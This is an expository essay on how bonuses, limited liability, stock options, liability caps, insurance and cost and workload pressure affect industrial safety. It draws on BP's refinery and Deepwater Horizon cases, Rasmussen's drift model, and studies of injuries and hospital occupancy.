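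Major accidents are hard to include in a bonus because they are so rare. A refinery that explodes once in thirty years would pay full safety bonuses in the other twenty-nine, however badly it was run. A useful scheme has to measure something that happens more often and is connected to the disaster. For drilling, Hopkins suggests counting kicks and the time crews take to recognize them. Another possible measure is the number of failures in the cement that seals a well, which by one estimate precede about half of the blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico. Hopkins also proposes tracking the ratio of planned maintenance to breakdown repairs, and the number of times managers authorize staff to override a safety system.

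Hopkins concedes that indicators from further back in the chain of causes are less closely connected with the disaster and harder to make people take seriously. Progress seems to have been slow. *Risky Rewards*, Hopkins and Maslen's book on company bonuses, drew partly on the study of 11 companies. Judith Hackitt, who then chaired Britain's safety regulator, commented on the book that major-hazard industries still had a very long way to go in developing meaningful indicators of process safety, whether or not they linked them to pay. Hackitt also saw an inherent conflict between process safety, which is long-term, and executive pay, which almost inevitably focuses on the short term.

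### Hidden injuries and paper compliance

People whose pay depends on a figure have a reason to improve it without improving the plant. A BP team that investigated the 2004 furnace fire concluded that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed unreported incidents as a key risk and attributed them to fear of the consequences. The vent system that failed had been involved in eight incidents before the explosion. Three were not recorded in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

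Fear of blame and hope of a bonus can both keep workers from reporting injuries, and the Texas City evidence does not separate the two effects. Research elsewhere does not settle the question either. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared construction companies' official injury logs with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to log 81 per cent of the injuries they should have recorded, against 47 per cent at companies with a good one. Injury rates may therefore be least reliable where the danger is greatest, but this finding concerns safety climate rather than bonuses. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of whether safety incentive programmes affected injury reporting. Neither found a link, although several experts told the office that rewards for low injury rates could discourage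 workers from reporting injuries.

Hopkins's early-warning indicators might be even easier to manipulate than injury rates. An injury is harder to hide because the worker may need a doctor, but a drilling crew that controls a kick can leave it out of the log. A company could reduce the temptation by rewarding crews for recognizing kicks quickly instead of for having few. It could also rely on data that instruments record automatically. At Texas City, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level transmitter in more than three-quarters of the startups over the previous five years. Operators did not report this, but the computer had stored the readings, and managers could have found the pattern there.

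### Later attempts to pay for safety

BP changed its incentives soon after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In October 2010 its new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told employees that the company would judge fourth-quarter performance solely on each business's progress in reducing operational risks and meeting safety and compliance standards. Rowell (2010), in *Safety Versus the Bottom Line*, notes that a pay consultant called the measure highly unusual and thought it might alarm shareholders. The rule was an extreme answer to the multitask problem because it removed the competing rewards, but it covered only one quarter.

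BP then settled on a mixture of safety and financial measures. By 2013, according to its annual reports, safety and operational risk accounted for 30 per cent of executive directors' annual bonuses, and financial and operating results for the other 70. The safety part now included leaks and serious process safety events as well as injuries. BP recorded 74 process safety events in the most serious category in 2011 and 20 in 2013. However, it had sold many of its operations in the meantime and had also given its safety specialists more independence from commercial managers, so it is impossible to say how much the bonuses contributed to the fall. A fatal accident still occurred in 2022, when a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, started a fire that killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2025).

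Companies outside the oil industry have made similar changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and Boeing revised its annual bonuses within months. In the division that makes commercial aircraft, 60 per cent of the bonus would depend on safety and quality. Financial results had determined 75 per cent, and still did in the defence and services divisions. The divisions could in principle be compared, but they do different work, and American regulators increased their inspections of the commercial factories at the same time, so even a clear improvement there would be hard to attribute to the bonus.

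Microsoft applied the idea to computer security after hackers broke into the email accounts of senior American officials in 2023. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that, starting that July, cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses. Security would also become part of every employee's performance review.

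A percentage of the bonus can exaggerate how much pay is at stake, because top executives receive most of their pay in shares. For the year ending June 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board for a smaller cash bonus because of the company's security failures, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63 per cent, to $79 million.

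## Why capped losses reward rare, large risks

Companies usually pay executives in shares so that they care about the same things as shareholders. This protects the public from accidents only if shareholders stand to lose enough when one happens. Often they don't, because of limited liability, the legal rule that owners can lose no more than they invested. The rule matters most for tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. A company can pay for small mishaps itself, but most of a very large loss may fall on other people.

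### The shareholder's payoff

Suppose a company is worth *V* on the day its debts of *D* fall due. Lenders have the first claim. Shareholders keep whatever remains, and if nothing remains they can walk away, so they receive

max(*V* − *D*, 0),

which means *V* − *D* or zero, whichever is larger. On a graph, this payoff stays flat at zero until *V* reaches *D* and then rises. Economists call it convex because the line bends upward. A convex payoff rises with good outcomes but falls little or not at all with very bad ones.

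Imagine a company that owes 90. Its managers can follow a safe plan that leaves the company worth 100, or take a gamble that leaves it worth either 150 or 40, with equal probability.

| | Company's value | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Gamble, if it succeeds | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Gamble, if it fails | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 95 | 65 | 30 |

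The gamble lowers the company's average value by 5 but triples shareholders' expected payoff. Lenders lose 25 on average, of which 20 goes to shareholders and 5 is wasted.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) analysed this conflict in general terms by treating shares as a call option, a right to buy the company back from its lenders for *D*. A wider spread of possible outcomes makes an option more valuable because its holder collects the extra gains and can refuse the extra losses. They compared the shareholders' position to playing poker with borrowed money and a very small stake of one's own.

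Variance doesn't help the shareholders of a company that is far from insolvency. If the company in the table owed only 20, the safe plan would give them 80 and the gamble an average of 75, so they would turn the gamble down. The temptation to gamble is greatest in companies that are deep in debt or close to failure.

Jensen and Meckling thought that lenders could largely protect themselves. A lender who foresees the gamble will charge more interest or restrict what the company may do, so the owners bear the cost of their own incentive to gamble. Jensen and Meckling also saw a practical reason for limited liability, since without it every shareholder in General Motors would need to track the company's debts and the other shareholders' wealth. Unlike lenders, people who live beside a refinery have no contract with its owners, so they can't charge more when the risk rises.

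### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Lawyers call someone judgment proof if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 like one that costs others $30,000, because either would take everything the person has. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

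Suppose the company in the table, whose shareholders have 10 to lose, can save 1 a year by skipping a safeguard. Skipping it adds a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that does harm worth 500. The expected loss to society is 0.01 × 500 = 5 a year, but the expected loss to shareholders is only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which leaves them 0.9 a year better off on average. They would have a financial reason to keep the safeguard because of liability only if they could lose more than 100, since 0.01 × 100 = 1.

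Nobody in this example has misjudged the danger, so a better risk assessment would not change the decision. A training course on rare disasters would change it only if the course made the owners willing to give up money for other people's safety.

The threshold of 100 assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which only careless companies pay, gives a stronger incentive. Suppose the yearly chance of the accident is 2 per cent with the safeguard and 3 per cent without it. The safeguard removes a third of the company's expected payments under strict liability, but all of them under negligence. A company with only 34 to lose would therefore keep the safeguard under negligence, because its expected payments without it, 0.03 × 34, are just over the safeguard's yearly cost of 1. The negligence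 rule works only if a court can establish afterwards that the safeguard was missing and that a careful company would have had it.

The model leaves out several reasons for care. Most managers don't want to kill anyone, and some fear prison. A profitable company can lose its future profits as well as its present assets, so its balance sheet may understate how much it has to lose. But owners can deliberately reduce that amount by putting dangerous work into a small subsidiary, or by borrowing on terms that put lenders' claims ahead of accident victims' claims.

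### The manager who leaves first

Limited liability does not explain the disasters at BP well, because BP could pay for them and stay in business. If a company with 1,000 to lose skipped the safeguard, it would bear the full 500 after an accident, and its owners would be worse off by an average of 4 a year.

But the owners seldom make such decisions themselves. Suppose a manager stays for five years and receives a tenth of any savings as a bonus, or 0.1 a year. The chance that skipping the safeguard causes no accident in that time is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. In that case, the manager collects five bonuses and leaves with a reputation for controlling costs, and a successor inherits the risk. If an accident does happen, the manager may lose the job but will probably keep the earlier bonuses.

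*Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2011), which analyses the safety culture of oil companies, distinguishes the problem that a company may not bear the full cost of a spill from the problem that its employees may have different interests from its owners. Paying managers in shares addresses only the second problem. A large enough shareholding could persuade the manager of a company with 1,000 to lose to keep the safeguard, but in a company with 10 to lose, it would give the manager the owners' reason to skip it.

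### Bankers' pay before 2008

Banks are a good place to look for evidence because they rely heavily on borrowed money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied a sample of large American banks. At the end of 2006, the banks' tangible equity, roughly what shareholders would have left after the debts were repaid, averaged 6.7 per cent of their tangible assets, compared with 10 per cent for the company in the table.

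After the 2008 financial crisis, many people argued that bankers' pay could not have encouraged recklessness, because the executives had lost fortunes too. Two investment banks had collapsed that year. Bear Stearns sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September. The shares held by each bank's longtime chief executive had fallen more than $900 million from their peak value.

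Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman took out before the banks collapsed. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. Their holdings had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million at the start of that period, so they came out well ahead, while investors who held the shares throughout lost most of their money. The banks did not recover any of the bonuses, even though the profits behind them had vanished.

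This shows that the executives could gain from short-term results even if disaster followed, but not that they took risks for that reason. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse, since they would have sold all their shares if they had. They also accept that the executives may have failed to recognize the risks. The study covers only two banks, both of which failed, so it can't compare them with banks that paid their executives differently.

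Fahlenbrach and Stulz made that comparison across 95 banks. Banks whose chief executives held more shares and options did no better, which is evidence against the idea that poor alignment with shareholders caused the trouble. On one measure, they did worse. A bank's return from July 2007 to December 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower when its chief executive's personal gain from a 1 per cent rise in the share price was one standard deviation larger. The relationship was not statistically significant when they instead used the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned.

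The chief executives had a lot to lose. The median one held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay, and on average about 40 per cent of the annual bonus came in equity that the executives could not cash in for several years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that chief executives sold their holdings ahead of the crisis. They think the chief executives took risks that they believed shareholders would welcome, and that these risks turned out badly.

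That fits the theory of limited liability fairly well, because shareholders in an indebted bank can gain from risks that hurt its lenders and the public. But they also found that banks did no worse when their chief executives' wealth was more sensitive to volatility (how much the share price moves up and down), which counts against the theory. Larger cash bonuses did not predict worse results either, after allowing for other differences between the banks. The simplest explanation may be that most bankers made the same mistake about mortgages, however they were paid.

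Bhagat and Bolton (2011) note that the American and European governments that regulated bankers' pay after the crisis assumed this pay had caused excessive risk-taking. The evidence from these two studies is too weak to establish that. The studies also concern losses that fell on shareholders as well as on lenders and taxpayers. An explosion may kill workers and neighbours but cost shareholders relatively little, so even a perfect study of bank returns would not measure the incentive in Shavell's model.

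### Experiments with stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the share price falls below that price, the option becomes worthless, but its value can't go below zero. This adds a second convex payoff on top of the shareholders' own. The effect on behaviour is not obvious, however, because an executive whose options are already valuable may become more cautious to protect them, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

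Comparing companies that grant many options with those that grant few doesn't settle whether options cause risk-taking, since a board may choose options because its business is risky or because it wants more risk. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in options or in risk that boards did not choose for these reasons.

Shue and Townsend, in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, measured the effect of option grants that jump at particular times under multi-year pay plans. A 10 per cent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's share price by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent, mostly because the company borrowed more. This is good evidence that options cause financial risk-taking, but it isn't evidence about accidents, though heavier borrowing leaves shareholders with less of their own money to lose in one.

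Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2011), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking*, studied companies that faced greater legal risk because their workers were exposed to a newly identified carcinogen. In the later version, *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (2013), managers with less convex pay responded more cautiously, cutting debt and research spending and building up cash. The extra cash could help a company compensate workers who fell ill, but these financial precautions didn't necessarily reduce workers' exposure.

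Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) studied an outcome closer to safety, workplace violations. They found more violations, and more severe ones, at companies where the chief executive's wealth rose more with share-price volatility. They also studied the effects of a 2005 accounting rule that made companies record stock options as an expense. Companies granted fewer options after the rule, and violations became fewer and less severe, according to the University of Exeter's *Awarding stocks to CEOs can increase workplace misconduct*.

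The rule makes this study stronger evidence of causation than a correlation alone would be. But recorded violations depend on inspectors as well as working conditions, and the rule also affected ordinary employees' stock options. These options may improve safety by encouraging employees to stay and cooperate, so the rule could have had opposing effects on safety within the same company.

Other results are correlations. Chief executives with more option pay had more product recalls, as the Mendoza College of Business' *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* reports. Companies that only just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts have injury rates 12 per cent higher than others, according to research by Caskey and Ozel described in EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?*

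Refinery explosions are too rare to study with the methods researchers use for recalls and injuries, which are more common. Options increase financial risk and probably workplace violations, so it is reasonable to infer that they also make explosions more likely. But this remains an inference, especially since injury rates were such a poor guide to the risk of an explosion at Texas City.

### Paying managers later, or taking the money back

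The most common proposal for managers who leave too early is deferred pay, in which a company holds back part of a bonus for some years and cancels it if things go wrong. Bebchuk and colleagues want pay to depend more on long-term results and less on short-term ones.

In the running example, deferring bonuses does little to deter the manager from skipping the safeguard. Suppose the company holds the manager's five bonuses for another ten years, and nobody restores the safeguard. The chance of an accident over the fifteen years is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14 per cent, so the manager still has an 86 per cent chance of collecting the bonuses. The most the manager can lose is the 0.5 in deferred bonuses, which the manager would not have earned without skipping the safeguard.

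If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent, the manager must stand to lose something worth more than 10 to them, a hundred times the yearly bonus of 0.1, for the risk to outweigh the bonus. Deferral could put that much at stake only if the company also put most of the manager's other pay and savings at risk. It would be easier for the company to stop rewarding cost reductions that come from skipping safeguards, if it can recognize them.

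Deferring pay is more likely to work when a danger builds up slowly, as corrosion does, and becomes visible within a few years. Even then, an executive can cancel the loss on deferred shares by making a side bet that pays out if the company's share price falls. ThinkAdvisor's *Harvard's Bebchuk Urges More Shareholder Control of Executive Pay* (2010) lists rules against such bets among Bebchuk's proposed reforms. Deferral also gives managers a reason to keep quiet about warning signs until they are paid.

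A clawback lets a company reclaim pay that an executive has already received, including money the company didn't think to hold back. This is harder than cancelling a payment, because the executive may have spent the money or may fight the claim in court, and directors may not want to sue a former colleague. The contract also has to specify what triggers the clawback. American listing rules require companies to reclaim some executive pay after correcting serious errors in their accounts, but a refinery explosion alone would not trigger that requirement.

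Debt-like pay is meant to change an executive's incentives by promising a fixed sum, such as an unsecured pension, that the executive loses if the company fails. Suppose a manager owns 1 per cent of the shares in the company from the table. The safe plan is worth 0.1 to the manager, and the gamble 0.3. If the manager also holds 1 per cent of the debt, the safe plan is worth 1 and the gamble 0.95, so the manager no longer has a financial reason to gamble.

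This protects lenders better than it protects the public. If an accident destroyed the company's entire value of 100, the manager would lose 1. At a 1 per cent annual chance, the manager's expected loss is 0.01 a year, which only cancels their share of the saving from skipping the safeguard. Society's expected loss would still be 5. If the company were rich enough to survive the accident, the debt would keep its value and the manager would lose nothing on it. Making the manager forfeit a fixed sum after a major accident, whether or not the company survives, would target the risk more directly, but the sum would still have to be very large.

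### The offshore oil liability cap

Governments can also change what the company itself stands to lose. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore oil facility must pay the full cost of removing spilled oil. Congress limited the company's liability for other damages, such as lost income for people who fish nearby, to $75 million.

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which regulates offshore leases, raised the cap to $133.65 million to match the rise in consumer prices since 1990 (BOEM, 2014). By the time that change took effect in January 2015, inflation had eroded the cap to a little over half its original value. The Bureau raised it again, from about $137.7 million to $167.8 million, also only to adjust for inflation (BOEM, 2023). In real terms, the cap therefore remains close to the one Congress set twenty years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

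A cap matters most for companies that could afford to pay more. In the running example, a cap of 50 would reduce a rich company's expected loss from 5 a year to 0.5, so the company would gain by skipping the safeguard. Abolishing the cap would remove that gain, but it would make no difference to the company with 10 to lose, which would run out of money before it reached the cap.

Cohen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about offshore drilling, where raising the cap alone could have little effect on small companies that would declare bankruptcy after a large spill. Larger companies may also have to pay more than the cap. It does not apply if a company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety regulation, and BP waived it after Deepwater Horizon and paid many times the limit. Because a company planning a well can't be sure of paying only the capped amount, the cap probably distorts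 its decisions less than a guaranteed limit would.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could affect companies that a higher cap doesn't, but they have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In the running example, full cover would cost at least 5 a year if the company skipped the safeguard, and 98 per cent of that premium would cover harm the company wouldn't have to pay for if it were uninsured.

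If the law requires full cover, whether the company keeps the safeguard depends on whether the insurer can check for it. If the insurer can, it will charge 5 a year more when the safeguard is missing, and the company will keep the safeguard to avoid the extra premium. If the insurer can't, it will charge the same premium either way, so the company saves 1 by skipping the safeguard and no longer risks even its own 10. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful than it would be with no insurance, as Shavell showed, though it would at least ensure that victims were compensated.

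Insurers can probably inspect a valve more easily than they can judge whether a crew is well trained or whether managers listen to warnings. Because disasters are rare, insurers also have few past losses to base prices on, and the same would be true for AI. An insurer can become judgment proof too, if one accident costs more than the insurer has.

A government could instead require companies to own a minimum amount of assets. In the running example, a minimum slightly above 100 would be enough to make the company keep the safeguard, even though the full harm is 500. But such a rule shuts out some worthwhile companies. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A careful owner might be willing to pay that amount but not have millions in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements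 and compulsory liability insurance*, again found that asset rules can exclude such owners and that insurance can weaken incentives when insurers cannot observe care.

Because each remedy has gaps, Cohen and colleagues recommend combining them for offshore drilling. They would set a separate cap for each well, equal to the cost to society of its worst plausible spill, and require insurance up to that amount. They also want stronger government oversight. A regulator can order a company to install a safeguard even if the company has little to lose. Shavell objects that the regulator has to know which safeguards to order, and that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may drill a well that isn't worth the danger.

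American rules require offshore operators to show that they can pay for a spill. According to a notice from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, some do so through self-insurance, relying on their own finances. Self-insurance brings in no outside insurer with a reason to inspect the well.

Such requirements are also politically fragile, because they cost the most for companies with the least money. A 2024 rule required offshore companies to provide about $6.9 billion in additional financial guarantees, mainly to cover the cost of dismantling old wells and platforms. In March 2026 the government proposed to reverse much of it. Small businesses, which make up most offshore operators, would have had to provide about $6 billion of the total, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Moves to Cut Red Tape* (2026). The department expected the change to save the industry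 $484 million a year, or about 7 per cent of the sum guaranteed. That may be a serious expense for a small driller, but small drillers are also the companies most likely to leave others to pay their costs.

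## How cost and workload pressure moves work toward the limit of safety

Bonuses and limited liability give some people a reason to accept risk. But work can also become dangerous when nobody profits from the danger or decides to accept it. Jens Rasmussen was a Danish researcher who had started out designing control systems for hazardous plants. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that major accidents often grow out of small, reasonable savings of money and effort by people who can't see each other's decisions.

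### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen pictures work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organization goes broke if work crosses one of them, and the staff can't cope with the workload if it crosses another. An accident may happen if work crosses the third, the boundary of safe performance. People have a good deal of freedom inside the space because no instruction covers every situation. They keep trying small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules.

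Managers ask for more output at lower cost, which moves work away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do things, which moves it away from exhaustion. Together, these pressures tend to push work toward the boundary of safe performance, a process called migration.

People notice immediately when they overspend a budget or work a double shift, but a skipped check usually has no visible effect, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence and the other layers still work. How much one person can safely skip therefore depends on what people elsewhere have already skipped.

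Budgets, targets and staffing levels are part of an organization's structure, so the organization can change how much pressure they create. But people also save effort when they aren't rewarded for it, so structural change can probably slow the drift toward the limit of safety but not stop it.

Rasmussen traces the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to decisions in separate parts of the business. The ship left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. It was less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and it carried too many passengers. Managers had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge from another route, and the crew had to change how they docked because the berth was different. They were short of time and had started taking unsafe shortcuts.

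Rasmussen thinks that if someone had prevented the final mistake in such a case, a different one would very likely have caused the accident later. Nobody can check this claim, but it explains why he doubts remedies aimed at the person who made the last mistake.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), the organizational researcher Scott Snook described a related process that he called practical drift. The book examines how American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each unit had gradually replaced the written rules with habits that suited its own work, while assuming the other units still followed the rules. The habits did little harm until the units had to depend on each other. Cost matters less in this account than in Rasmussen's, but in both, sensible local changes combine to produce a result nobody intended.

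### Why a campaign wears off

A simple calculation can help compare safety campaigns with structural change when work is moving toward the limit of safety. Suppose a plant has a safety margin of 10 units and pressure uses up 0.2 units a month on average. The margin then lasts about 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 months. Managers could run a campaign that immediately restores 2 units, or they could halve the pressure.

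| | Margin after 10 months | Margin after 40 months | Average time until the margin runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 8 | 2 | 50 months |
| One campaign | 10 | 4 | 60 months |
| Half the pressure | 9 | 6 | 100 months |

The campaign keeps the plant from reaching the safety boundary for another 10 months, and halving the pressure does so for another 50. But halving the pressure takes 20 months to add as much safety margin as the campaign, which is too long for a plant already close to the boundary.

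Repeating the campaign every 10 months would keep the margin steady as long as the campaigns continued. Rasmussen likewise writes that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because it works only while it continually counteracts the pressures of the job.

These figures are averages, and chance makes a large difference to how long a plant's margin lasts. If ordinary variation moves the margin up or down by about 1 unit in a typical month, half of such plants would run out of margin within about 40 months, and roughly 2 per cent within the first year.

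The calculation favours structural change because it assumes that a campaign changes the margin once, while structural change lowers the monthly loss for good. But if a campaign leaves a lasting norm, such as a crew's refusal to work with a disabled alarm, it also lowers the monthly loss, and a maintenance budget increase that lasts only a year is more like a campaign. The calculation also ignores cost. If both measures are one-off purchases, halving the pressure is better value only if it costs less than five times as much as the campaign.

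### Seeing drift only in hindsight

Rasmussen drew his evidence for migration toward the limit of safety largely from reports on disasters, including Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. An investigator who knows that an accident happened can make almost any series of cost cuts look like a path toward it. Rasmussen notes that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following the rules exactly. Investigators would therefore find plenty of departures from procedure at plants that never had an accident.

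Dekker and Nyce (2013) point out in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* that several accounts of an accident are always possible, and that the one backed by the most powerful interests tends to win. After two Boeing 737 crashes, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pressed the wrong rudder pedal, but the rudder's power-control units turned out to need a very expensive fix. An account based on drift deserves the same suspicion as any other. Drift is easy to see in the schedule pressure before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, or in shorter safety testing at AI companies. But if every disaster counts as drift, and every year without one means only that some margin was left, no evidence could count against the theory.

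The theory can be tested by choosing measures of pressure and safety before anything goes wrong. For example, it predicts that overdue inspections will pile up at plants with deep budget cuts. If they stayed level for years at most such plants, there would be good reason to doubt the theory. The closest studies to this kind of test select companies or hospitals by the pressure they are under and then look at the harm, rather than starting from a disaster and working backwards.

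### Profit forecasts and injuries

A company's share price can fall sharply when it misses analysts' profit forecasts even slightly. eBay's fell 22 per cent when it missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers who expect to fall just short have a strong reason to cut spending or speed up work before the quarter ends.

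Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for the effect on injuries in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, the source of the 12 per cent figure mentioned earlier. They treated companies that met the earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than 2 cents a share, as the most likely to have been under pressure. They matched the financial results of 868 companies with official injury records from their workplaces for 2002 to 2011.

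UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports a median injury rate of 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that just made the earnings forecast and 3.69 at the rest. After allowing for other differences, the gap was 5 to 15 per cent. Among the companies under pressure, injuries were higher where each employee produced more and where the company had cut discretionary spending. These two factors correspond roughly to the workload and cost pressures in Rasmussen's model.

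The gap was smaller in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which can be hard to win with a poor safety record. This fits the structural view well, since each condition either makes injuries more expensive or gives workers some power to resist.

The comparison still can't establish that forecasts cause injuries, because managers who will do anything to hit a target may be careless about safety in other years as well. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, perhaps because analysts also monitor managers. Any harm may therefore come from the pressure to hit a target rather than from investors' scrutiny.

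### Debt, cash and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied whether companies neglect safety when they are short of money. They used 43,721 annual records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. Comparing each workplace with itself over time, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the parent company's debt, relative to its assets, was followed by a 5.6 per cent higher injury rate the next year. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt, but they warn against treating this as strong evidence of causation.

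They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a new law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent.
- The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Large swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil producers, which also owned workplaces outside the oil business.

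In all three cases, injuries fell when cash increased and rose when it decreased. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow moved the injury rate by an estimated 8 to 12 per cent. Each test has weaknesses. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the credit crisis. The oil test covered workplaces from only 19 oil producers. The tax result was no longer statistically significant in one of two models when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry. But to explain these results, a hidden factor would have to produce the same pattern in all three tests, so a shortage of money is the most plausible explanation.

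Limited liability could instead explain the link with debt, because owners of indebted companies have less to lose. The evidence from cash windfalls fits a shortage of money better, though a windfall also gives owners a little more to lose. This evidence also suggests that safety can recover when pressure eases, a possibility the calculation with the shrinking margin did not include.

Lenders can add to the pressure when a company breaks the terms of its loan, which often gives them influence over it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the cost-cutting they then demand makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees. The restrictions that Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to impose may therefore protect the lenders' money but not the workers.

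All these studies count injuries, which are a poor measure of explosion risk. Cohn and Wardlaw cite earlier research that found that airlines with thinner operating margins had more serious accidents, and that deaths in Chinese coal mines rose with the companies' debt. They also cite a small study that found fewer safety violations at indebted companies, although a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

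### Hospitals that are nearly full

Hospitals provide better evidence about workload, because they record both how full they are and how many patients die. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2013) analysed 82,280 patients with heart attacks, strokes and four other dangerous conditions at 83 German hospitals. They expected deaths to stay level as a department filled up and then rise suddenly. At first, a department can use spare beds, bring in temporary staff or cancel planned operations, and its doctors and nurses will work harder for a while. Once these reserves run out, staff start to cut corners even with very sick patients, and stress causes more mistakes.

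Deaths followed this pattern, showing no significant relationship with occupancy up to 92.5 per cent but rising steeply above it. About 17 per cent of patients had been in a department above that level during their first week. Kuntz and colleagues attributed 78 of the 541 deaths among these patients, or about one in seven, to high occupancy.

Busy hospitals send healthier patients home early, so the remaining patients are sicker. The researchers accounted for this by keeping discharged patients in the calculation as survivors, and a second method gave almost the same threshold. However, they had no reliable count of beds and defined a department's capacity as the highest number of patients it held on any night, so a manager cannot simply apply the 92.5 per cent threshold to a list of beds.

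If the threshold is real, a manager who raises occupancy from 80 to 90 per cent saves money and sees no extra deaths. The manager concludes that fuller wards are safe, when a small further increase would make them unsafe.

In a 2005 paper, Richard Cook and Rasmussen used the phrase "going solid" to describe what happens when hospitals are full. Nuclear plant operators use it for a vessel that has filled with water, leaving no steam to cushion changes in pressure. When intensive care is full, patients can't leave the recovery room, so surgeons can't start new operations. A delay in one ward then spreads through the whole hospital.

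In 2001 Rogelio Oliva and John Sterman simulated a service organization in which the interaction between demand and managers' responses can wear down quality over time. A simulation like this shows that gradual erosion can follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often it happens. Rasmussen's own model is harder to simulate because he drew its boundaries and pressures in a diagram without numbers.

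Results from other hospitals are less clear. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022), in *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, studied English hospitals from 2010 to 2018. Occupancy 5 percentage points higher was associated with 1.1 per cent higher overall mortality and 3.1 per cent higher mortality after surgery. But the association with overall mortality came from fuller hospitals having higher mortality year after year, and a given hospital's mortality did not clearly rise in its fuller years. Some other persistent difference between hospitals, such as poorer management, may explain both the crowding and the deaths. Yearly figures may also hide the short peaks in occupancy that mattered in Germany.

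Researchers also disagree about the occupancy level at which the danger starts. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* found that survival began to fall once intensive care units were about 70 per cent full. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality* describes harm rising steadily with occupancy, and more sharply above 90 per cent, but notes that nobody has run a prospective controlled study. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani do mention an English hospital trust that set out to reduce occupancy to 90 per cent over 32 months. Deaths fell, but this was only one trust.

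### Making the boundary visible

Rasmussen doubts that adding more safety margin counters migration for long, because people adapt. He cites studies in which drivers seem to have offset some of the benefit of anti-lock brakes by changing how they drove. He prefers to identify the limits of safe operation, show them to workers, and give workers a chance to practise coping near those limits.

To find the operating limits of a chemical plant, Rasmussen would start from the risk analysis that justified building it. Suppose the analysis assumes that staff test a backup pump every month. That assumption becomes an operating limit, and a test two weeks late counts as a warning even though the pump may be fine. Managers can watch such limits without waiting for an accident. Rasmussen conceded that finding the limits for less structured work was still a research problem.

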